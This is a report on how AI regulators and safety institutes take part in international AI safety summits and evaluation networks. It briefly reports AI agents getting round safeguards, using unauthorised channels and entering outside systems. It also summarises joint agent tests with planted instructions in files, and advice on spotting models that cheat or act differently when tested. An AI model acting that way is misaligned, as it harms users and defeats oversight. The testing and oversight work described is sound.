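# How AI regulators and competition authorities take part in international AI safety forums

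## Regulators, safety institutes and the forums where they meet

International AI safety forums are meetings and standing networks in which governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known is a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Another is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links the government bodies that test AI models. The authorities that enforce data protection, competition and communications law are mostly older than these forums and have legal powers over many of the companies whose AI the forums discuss. Some of these authorities have held seats in the forums, some have met alongside a summit, and many have kept to their own international bodies.

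A regulator is a public authority with legal power to investigate companies, fine them, and order them to do something or stop doing it. A safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models and usually has no power to punish anyone. The United Kingdom has a well-documented example of each.

### The ICO and the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after their release, funds outside research and briefs officials. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its research covers cyber attacks, the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models, and the chance that a model might evade human control.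 When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the technology secretary told the UK Parliament that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, as part of its *Machinery of Government changes*.

AISI sees unreleased models because companies choose to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI could not order the developers to share the models, and its access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the government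 announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which some recent writing calls the Information Commission, enforces the UK's data protection law. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can demand information from a company, inspect how the company handles personal data and order it to stop. It can also fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ignoring a demand for information is enough for the ICO to fine a company.

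In practice the ICO often negotiates, backed by these powers. By its own account in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), its talks with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes in their generative AI products, and some data processing stopped until the companies could meet their legal obligations. A larger result followed on 8 October 2026. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that ten developers had changed their data practices after the ICO's scrutiny. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, describes some of the changes as commitments still to be carried out and names the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO thus obtained promises from seven American companies and one each from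 Canada, China and Britain through its own domestic inquiry. It says it will check whether the companies keep them.

The two British bodies also came into direct contact that month. The ICO was responding to reports that some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got round safeguards, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems such as the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, which itself tests agents, about the testing and deployment of agents, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026). The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents.

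The ICO has strong powers, but only over the use of personal data. It could not act against a model that could help someone design a weapon if no personal data were involved. AISI studies such dangers but cannot forbid anything. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this gap to a long-standing British policy of regulating the uses of AI through existing authorities while leaving the development of the most advanced models alone. It proposes a new regulator to oversee that development. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding functions. The minister did not promise this and repeated that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

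Not every country divides the work this way. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and also belongs to the Network, alongside bodies that test models.

### What regulators already control

Data protection authorities can regulate how developers use personal data to train AI models. The training data consists of very large collections of text and images, much of it copied from the web, and includes people's names, opinions, photographs and medical details. Anyone who handles such data needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. They must also tell people how they use the data and let them object, correct errors and ask for erasure. In their commitments of October 2026, the developers promised clearer information about the use of personal data in training and better ways for people to exercise their rights.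 The ICO accepts, as Heaton notes, that there is still no simple way to remove one person's details from a trained model, which holds numerical weights rather than a file on each person.

The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI. Its three priority areas are foundation models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products; automated decisions in recruitment and public services; and facial recognition by the police (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares the expectations that the ICO published in October 2026 with those of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The two broadly agree but differ on the paperwork a developer must keep and on the treatment of especially sensitive data, such as data about health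 or religion.

Competition authorities deal with who owns and sells the resources needed to build AI. Developers need specialised chips and large amounts of rented (cloud) computing capacity, and few companies supply either. An authority can block a merger or attach conditions to it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission had sued to stop the deal and the British and EU authorities had opened in-depth reviews. An authority can also act against a dominant company that shuts out rivals, for instance a cloud provider that makes it expensive for customers to leave. Partnerships are harder for authorities to act against. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it found that Microsoft had not gained control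 of OpenAI, so the merger rules did not apply.

Communications regulators control harmful content mainly by regulating the services that carry it. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the UK government first proposed a new authority for online harms, then gave the powers to Ofcom, the existing regulator of broadcasting and telecoms. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms and search engines to assess the risk of illegal content, remove it and protect children. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An AI-generated image of child abuse on a social network falls under the same duties as a photograph. As passed in 2023, the Act applies to the services on which people encounter content, so a company that only trains a model and runs no such service is largely outside it.

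A single AI product, such as an assistant inside a search engine, can fall under all three kinds of law. It may use personal data, favour its owner's other products and show harmful material. To handle such overlaps, the UK has the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the ICO, the CMA, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority set up in 2020 to share good practice, avoid duplicated work and make regulation more coherent. The DRCF has no enforcement powers. Its members keep theirs, and it mostly produces advice and joint explanations. In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, for example, an ICO official and a CMA official explain how data protection, competition and consumer law support both open and closed foundation models (Almond and Hayter, 2025). The DRCF also has an innovation hub whose first topic is AI agents, according to Slaughter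 and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The DRCF is a national body, but it brings together regulators of different kinds, while most of the international forums below include either governments or regulators of one kind.

### The forums

| Forum | Founded | Who sits in it | Does its output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summit series | November 2023 | Governments, with international organisations, companies, academics and civil society | No. Declarations and voluntary pledges |
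| The Network | November 2024 | Safety institutes and similar government offices; ten founding members | No. Statements of intent, joint tests and shared methods |
| G7 | 1975 | Seven governments and the EU; their data protection and competition authorities also meet separately | No. Political communiqués |
| OECD | 1961; AI Principles in May 2019 | Member governments, through committees of officials | The AI Principles do not |
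| Global Privacy Assembly | 1979, under another name | Data protection authorities | No. Resolutions |
| International Competition Network | 2001 | Competition authorities | No. Recommended practices |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025; first meeting in July 2026 | UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | No |

None of these forums can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. The founding text of the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), uses typically cautious language, describing members as "technical organisations" that "plan" to advance research, build common testing practices and share results "as appropriate". The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its member states, but it issued its AI Principles as a recommendation. Regulators' participation matters in practice because the forums' conclusions bind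 developers only if a parliament turns them into law or a regulator applies them under an existing law.

The UN dialogue is the newest and broadest of these forums. Its first meeting, in Geneva, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Despite this turnout, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti used the meeting to ask, on behalf of about forty countries, for a process open to more than governments, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

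### Five forms of participation

"Taking part" can mean very different things, from signing a declaration to speaking in a hotel across the road. Five forms cover the cases:

- A seat of one's own: the regulator is a member or an invited participant under its own name and can speak and agree for itself.
- A place in a national delegation: the regulator's staff attend as part of their government's team, and the position they support is the government's.
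- A side event: the regulator organises or joins a meeting held alongside a summit, whose results are not part of the summit's official declaration.
- A regulators' own forum: the regulator meets its foreign counterparts in a body made up of regulators of one kind, such as the Global Privacy Assembly.
- Absence: the regulator has no seat at a given forum, no place in a delegation to it and no side event beside it.

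These forms can overlap. For example, a data protection authority may be absent from a summit but active in the Global Privacy Assembly during the same month. The difference between having a seat and having a place in a delegation matters most for authorities that are legally independent of ministers, because a delegate normally speaks for the government. Absence is the hardest form to prove, because a list of countries alone does not show whether a regulator's official attended as part of a delegation.

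### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit, the fifth in the series, at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028. The theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work.

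The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the groups that the summit will bring together: governments, international organisations, academia, business and civil society. It does not list regulators separately, though they could come under "governments", which would usually mean a place in a national delegation. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider lists the bodies on which Geneva can draw: UN forums, the OECD, the four earlier summits and "other international and regional organisations". The last phrase is broad enough to include the regulators' own forums, but he names none of them.

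Regulators still have two openings. The ministry leading the preparations includes the Federal Office of Communications, which supervises parts of Swiss broadcasting and telecoms, so one authority with regulatory duties is already close to the host. The organisers also plan a series of events in the months before the summit, called the "Road to Geneva", open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. A regulator that wants to be heard in Geneva without joining a delegation could try to hold one of these events.

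## What the summit attendance records show

Host governments' published lists and programmes are the most direct evidence of who took part in the summit series. Press reports and regulators' announcements fill some of the gaps. The official lists name only countries and organisations, so a regulator that isn't listed may still have been part of a delegation. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, because officials write much of a summit's declaration before the summit opens.

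### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped lead the British preparations for the summit, announced "around 100 attendees", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. He said the small venue and the organisers' wish for a tightly focused discussion meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Places would go to ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society representatives. Clifford said that only companies building the most powerful models would attend, so that they would face proper scrutiny. He did not mention the British authorities that already had legal powers to investigate these companies.

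The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dates from 31 October, the day before the summit opened. It has 120 entries: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations. The list has more organisations than Clifford's plan had people, so the organisers seem to have relaxed their limit. They also included industry bodies that build no powerful models, such as the trade association techUK and the security firm Trail of Bits.

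No national regulator is on the list. The closest is the European Commission, which appears among the multilateral organisations. It enforces EU competition law, but it also proposes legislation and represents the EU abroad, and the entry does not show which of its departments sent people. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, listed under academia and civil society, examines complaints against states and cannot fine companies.

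Public agencies could have their own entries. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government, has one. The organisers could have listed the ICO or the CMA in the same way if either had been coming as an invited participant.

The list leaves out the host, so it cannot show whether a British regulator's staff attended as part of the British team. A press report fills most of that gap. In *UK regulators to miss global AI Safety Summit next week*, published on 25 October by the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2023) reported that the UK's telecoms, data protection, financial and competition authorities (Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the CMA) would not attend, nor would representatives of the DRCF, the forum through which they cooperate.

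This is stronger evidence than a missing entry on a list, because it concerns particular authorities and makes it unlikely that they attended as unlisted members of the delegation. Both documents predate the summit, so neither records who actually came, but four authorities and their joint forum would all have had to change their plans within a week to attend. Hersey also pointed out that the summit was meant to make sense of different approaches to AI regulation around the world, which makes the absence of the host's own regulators more surprising. Lack of space is unlikely to be the whole reason, since 46 academic and civil society bodies had places.

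Side events did not make up for the regulators missing from the summit. UKTN named four hosts of events in the run-up: the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, techUK and the British Academy. None is a regulator, and all four were also on the official list.

### Seoul, May 2024

At the second summit, in Seoul, national leaders met by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. The summit used the same invitation list as Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 50 entries, fewer than half as many as Bletchley's.

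| Entries on the official list | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27, without the host | 20, including both hosts |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| National regulators under their own names | 0 | 0 |

If the organisers reused the Bletchley invitations, regulators who were not invited in 2023 had no new chance to attend in 2024. Safety institutes were better placed, although most were only months old. The UK government's programme for Seoul set aside part of the ministers' first session for presentations on the institutes' work, but had no similar item for regulators. The ministers' second session covered subjects including disinformation and bias, where some communications and data protection authorities already had duties.

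The Seoul list may be incomplete. According to the programme, representatives from 30 countries were due to attend the ministers' session, ten more countries than the list contains. A missing name is therefore weaker evidence of absence from Seoul than from Bletchley.

#### Did the EU commissioners stay away?

Three weeks before the summit, Reuters reported that the EU's "chief tech regulators" would not attend, referring to Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Věra Jourová, members of the European Commission whose responsibilities included competition and digital policy. An EU spokesperson confirmed their absence but did not rule out the EU sending someone else, according to the Reuters report published in Daily Sabah as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024).

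The Commission took part. It is on the official list, and *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists it among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. Neither source names its representative. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) refers only to "the representative of the European Union".

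The three commissioners probably stayed away, since their own side had confirmed it and no official record contradicts it. Some doubt remains because the Reuters report turned out to be wrong about Canada. The Canadian government had also said it would not attend, yet Canada appears on the official list and in the Japanese account.

Which Commission official travelled may have made little difference to the content of the Seoul texts. In a paper, the Council of the EU (2024), where the member states' governments meet, asked their ambassadors to back a plan for the Commission to negotiate and sign three Seoul texts on the EU's behalf. By then the member states' delegations had commented on drafts from mid-May, and officials had revised them. Ministers were due to approve the plan on 21 May, the day the summit opened, with some room for late changes. A European data protection authority that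 wanted different wording would have had to persuade its government or the Commission during those weeks, because a speech in Seoul would have come too late.

#### Signatures and delegations

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement, but eight of those countries are not on the official list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. China is on the list but did not sign. So a signature does not prove that a government attended, let alone that its regulators did.

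The official list records Japan's delegation only as "Japan". Nishida Shoji, parliamentary vice-minister at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, attended the ministers' sessions. His ministry regulates telecoms and broadcasting, as Ofcom does in Britain, so a body with regulatory powers was represented without appearing on the list. By the ministry's own account, Nishida spoke about Japan's new safety institute and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The account does not mention any remarks by him about regulating communications.

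### Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit was far larger. According to MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025), more than 1,500 politicians, business leaders and academics attended, and the discussion moved from safety and regulation towards investment. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes about 100 preparatory events around the world, followed by a week of meetings in Paris that began with a scientific conference and a cultural weekend. The summit opened on 10 February in the Grand Palais with a forum for governments, businesses and civil society.

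France also encouraged others to hold their own meetings. Boston Global Forum's *Paris AI Action Summit* reproduces a charter that set out how a meeting could become an "officially recognized side-event". A regulator could therefore speak under the summit's label without being on the main summit's programme, and telling the two apart takes some care.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had a place on the official programme in Paris and also co-organised a separate event. In *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), published on 6 February, the CNIL announced that its chair, Marie-Laure Denis, would join a round table at the Grand Palais on the use of AI against cyberattacks and information manipulation. No national regulator had its own place on the published lists for Bletchley or Seoul. The separate event, on 11 February, covered the CNIL's main business, the use of personal data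 in AI. The CNIL organised it with South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC, under the auspices of the OECD. The participating authorities planned to sign a joint declaration there, separate from the one that governments signed at the summit.

The CNIL listed nine appearances connected with the summit, and only the round table was at the Grand Palais. On 11 February alone, besides the event with the PIPC, its staff had engagements at three places:

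- At the International Chamber of Commerce, the head of its AI department was to discuss regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.
- The law firm Clifford Chance had invited its technology director to a discussion of trust in AI.
- At Station F, a campus for start-ups, the CNIL was to explain the EU AI Act to companies together with other French authorities. One of them was the DGCCRF, the government directorate that enforces consumer law and part of competition law.

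France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, also spoke at Station F that day. Its *Competition & AI* calls the event the "AI Action Summit Business Day", which sounds like part of the summit. The CNIL listed it as a side event organised by the start-up association France Digitale. The CNIL's label fits better, because the summit's declaration did not include the results of the business day.

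The authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, spoke there about competition between AI companies. Citing his speech, the Autorité calls new developers such as China's DeepSeek good news because they show that an endless race for size is not inevitable. It adds that regulators should not wait, because they can no longer intervene effectively once a few companies have irreversibly taken over a market.

Competition also came up at the summit itself, but a politician raised it. Hersey (2025), in *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues*, reports that on 10 February Jean-Noël Barrot, France's minister for Europe and foreign affairs, doubted that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's special competition rules for the largest digital platforms, would be enough for AI. He suggested that open-source technology might be the only answer. The head of the responsible French authority discussed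 competition with start-ups the next day.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Ravneet Kaur, chair of the Competition Commission of India (CCI), spoke on a panel at the fourth summit's main venue, the Bharat Mandapam convention centre, on 20 February (CCI, 2026). The panel was called "Unpacking Openness: Global Perspectives", and the other speakers included Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the Paris summit, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

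The AI Now Institute in New York and the Aapti Institute in Bangalore, both research organisations, convened the panel. Kaur spoke at the summit's venue and under her authority's name, but the Indian government did not host the session, so her appearance falls somewhere between a seat at the summit and a side event.

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), Kaur said that the CCI had already found harmful practices in digital markets such as search, mobile software, hotel booking and food delivery. Dominant companies favoured their own products, made customers take one product to get another, and imposed unfair terms through exclusive agreements. A CCI market study had found that similar problems could arise in AI, along with a risk that companies would charge people different prices according to where they live or how much they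 can afford.

She thought access to data, computing capacity and skilled people mattered most. She wanted companies that use AI to be open about what their systems do and how they govern them, and to audit themselves.

In response to a question, Kaur said that competition policy was essential to helping countries keep control over their own use of AI. If dominant companies can shut out rivals, or customers cannot take their data elsewhere, a country has less freedom to use AI according to its own priorities. This links competition authorities' work to sovereignty, which governments raised throughout the summit.

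She was more cautious about what the CCI could do. When a lawyer in the audience asked about intellectual property, Kaur answered that the CCI steps in only when a company abuses its position. Another questioner asked how an authority can tell whether an "open" AI model really makes it easier for rivals to enter a market, and whether this requires new methods. Kaur described the CCI's existing approach, in which it analyses each case separately and must establish an appreciable adverse effect on competition, but she did not propose a new test.

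Press coverage of the panel should be checked against the transcript. Chitravanshi's *‘Need to be alert about AI for transparency’*, in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, reported Kaur as saying that consumer welfare was not the most critical factor for the CCI. In the transcript, she calls it "one of the very critical things we look at".

Kaur spoke about Indian markets and the CCI's own work. She did not discuss the summit's declaration or cooperation with foreign authorities. The summit was originally planned for five days, and her panel met on the afternoon of the fifth. If governments prepared the New Delhi declaration the same way they had prepared the Seoul texts, her remarks came too late to affect it.

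It is less clear which other regulators spoke in New Delhi. CUTS's *The Talk* (2026), a bulletin from an Indian consumer policy organisation, reports discussions of concentrated computing capacity, slow enforcement in digital markets and data protection. Regulators work on these subjects, but the bulletin names no regulators, and the speakers could have been academics, companies or ministers.

The panel's moderator, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, evidently thought there had been too few enforcers at the summit. At the end she told Kaur she hoped "future summits see more enforcers at the table" and that someone from the Swiss government, the next host, was listening (Digital Watch has the full exchange). Her remark is one participant's impression after a week with hundreds of sessions, so it cannot replace a count of speakers.

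### The UN Global Dialogue, July 2026

The UN dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, counts more than 4,200 participants. Staff from some regulators were very probably among them, but the main public records are little help in identifying those staff.

The United Nations' *Featured Attendees* (2026) opens with Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, followed by Secretary-General António Guterres, the prime minister of Luxembourg and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the dialogue. The Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also lists Baerbock and Guterres first among the featured speakers for the opening ceremony. None of these people works for a regulator. The lists give some indication of whom the UN wanted to feature,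 but a regulator could still have spoken later in the programme.

A data protection authority could have spoken in any of several sessions, as part of a delegation or under its own name. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists two hours for governments on the first morning, then one hour for a mixed group of participants, with smaller afternoon sessions on AI's social and economic effects and on the divides between countries. Regulators may also have contributed before the meeting, since the ITU (2026), the UN agency for telecommunications, describes six months of regional, thematic and online consultations.

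The written statements are easier to examine, but they come from states and groups of states. EJIL: Talk! compared several and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach to AI on international human rights law, while the statements of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Both countries have a data protection authority, and either authority would probably have raised people's rights over their personal data if it had spoken for itself in Geneva.

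## The EU AI Office's record in the network of safety institutes

The Network's members work together all year, while a summit lasts a few days, and they publish some of the results. The Network therefore provides better evidence of what a regulator does after joining a forum than a summit guest list does. The EU AI Office is the clearest case. It has belonged to the Network from the start, and since August 2026 it has been able to seek fines against companies whose models other members test.

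### How the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) calls the members "technical organisations" and lists research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development as their four areas of work. It does not list enforcement. The members also used the phrase "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which was broad enough to cover the AI Office.

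The AI Office helped to shape one of the Network's first texts. According to the European Commission, it and the UK coordinated a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, which members were to endorse in San Francisco.

Britain and the US had both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes by July 2025, when the Network's members met in Vancouver and discussed dropping it from the Network's name too. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that some members objected and the proposal failed. He also said that the members had agreed to keep working together although their governments' approaches were diverging, and that the UK would take over the leadership from the US after November.

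Five months later, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (9 December 2025), presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing and did not mention the earlier objections.

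The change suited the US government. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026), the American member wanted the Network's technical practices to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. That member is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and its tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards. The AI Office enforces compulsory rules, so the two members need good tests for different purposes.

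UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points about good testing on which the network's members had agreed by February 2026. For example, evaluators should state the purpose of a test, make it repeatable, report uncertainty and consider different languages. The members left other questions open, including what information evaluators should share.

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference and with companies and civil society organisations present. It had just finished its first best practice document. Several members wrote posts on the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about sharing information and France about priorities when resources are short. The AI Office's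 Safety Unit also contributed a post, according to the Canadian one, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The members plan to work next on guidance for testing AI agents.

### The third joint test

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The third was the largest and focused on AI agents. Its main purpose was to find out how best to test agents rather than to rank models, so the organisers replaced the models' names with letters.

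| | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | UK |
| Tests run by | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Models | A and B as agents, C and D as judges | E and F as agents |
| Tasks | About 1,500 in nine languages | 40 from the Cybench test set and 79 from Intercode |
| Main measure | Share of tasks handled safely | Share of tasks solved |

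In the tests on leaks and fraud, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The rest were vague or carried a hidden risk. For example, an agent might have to send information to one of several people with the same name, and it passed if it asked which one.

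The agents handled only about 40% of the tasks safely in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for Model A, a large closed model, and 35% for Model B, a smaller open one. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best rates reached about 99%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that the two exercises used different models and topics and that the agent exercise, the third in the series, had a small dataset, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

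The exercise also tested whether AI models could do the marking. Model C disagreed with human markers on about 23% of tasks and Model D on about 28%. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the humans, so a regulator that relied on automated marking alone would risk passing unsafe agents.

In the cybersecurity tests, the agents attempted "capture the flag" tasks, in which they look for hidden text by exploiting weaknesses in a practice system. The three members first ran both models with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Then they changed one setting at a time.

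Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had reached the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, the harder test set. The model seems to have used up its tokens on approaches that weren't working. Faults in the practice systems turned up in 13–40% of failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

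Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. Higher temperatures hurt one model's performance and left the other's largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as E, but it is F in UK AISI's summary, so one account has probably swapped the labels. Either way, testers should tune the temperature for each model.

In the third exercise, the AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and it helped to analyse the records of what the agents did. This was a clearly larger role than in the second exercise, to which the Commission contributed input and analysis (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*). *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr,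 Uuk and colleagues, 2025) noted in March 2025 that the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations.

The exercise is good evidence that a regulator can do technical work alongside safety institutes, but it provides little evidence on whether companies mind the regulator taking part. Models E and F were open-source, so developers did not have to share anything confidential with the testers, and the AI Office had no power to fine anyone at the time.

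### Can the best practice document serve as evidence?

The Network, which also goes by the abbreviation NAAIMES, wrote its first guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for businesses and governments. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software marks a model's answers. The Australian government published it on 24 July, in the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Its main recommendations are practical:

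- Define exactly what the test measures before running it, and check that the questions measure that.
- Avoid test sets that are too easy to separate the best models, or whose questions may have been in the models' training data.
- Use different questions for adjusting the prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests 70–80% for adjusting and 20–30% for the score.
- Compare a sample of the automated marks with human marks.
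- Keep full records of each run, including the exact version of the model and all settings.
- Look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and for signs that a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

The document does not cover many of the tests that matter most for safety, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the founding members had planned to develop shared approaches to this.

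The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce those models' serious, large-scale risks, which it calls systemic risks. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to do this. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. NAAIMES points out in a footnote that an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test itself and beyond it.

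A developer that gives the AI Office a test result as evidence under the Act could therefore cite the guidance to explain why the method was sound, and full records would let the Office check the result. But following the guidance does not prove that a developer has met its duties. A developer might run a flawless multiple-choice test of a model's knowledge of biology and still have failed to examine whether the model's safeguards work.

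### The AI Office's powers since 2 August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not penalise a developer that ignored them. During that year the AI Office worked rather like a safety institute, through what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers of compulsion, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out article by article:

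- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. A developer that fails to answer, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can do this if the documents are insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
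- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to how the Commission settles some competition cases.

The Commission said before August that dialogue would remain its first choice and that "in one important way, nothing changes". But the AI Office can now back that dialogue with formal powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the office had sent the two companies information requests because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

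These powers may not cover every model that safety institutes see. Anthropic's Mythos has strong hacking abilities, but *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by lawyers at CMS, says the company could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. If that is right, the AI Office still depends on developers' goodwill for early access to some unreleased models.

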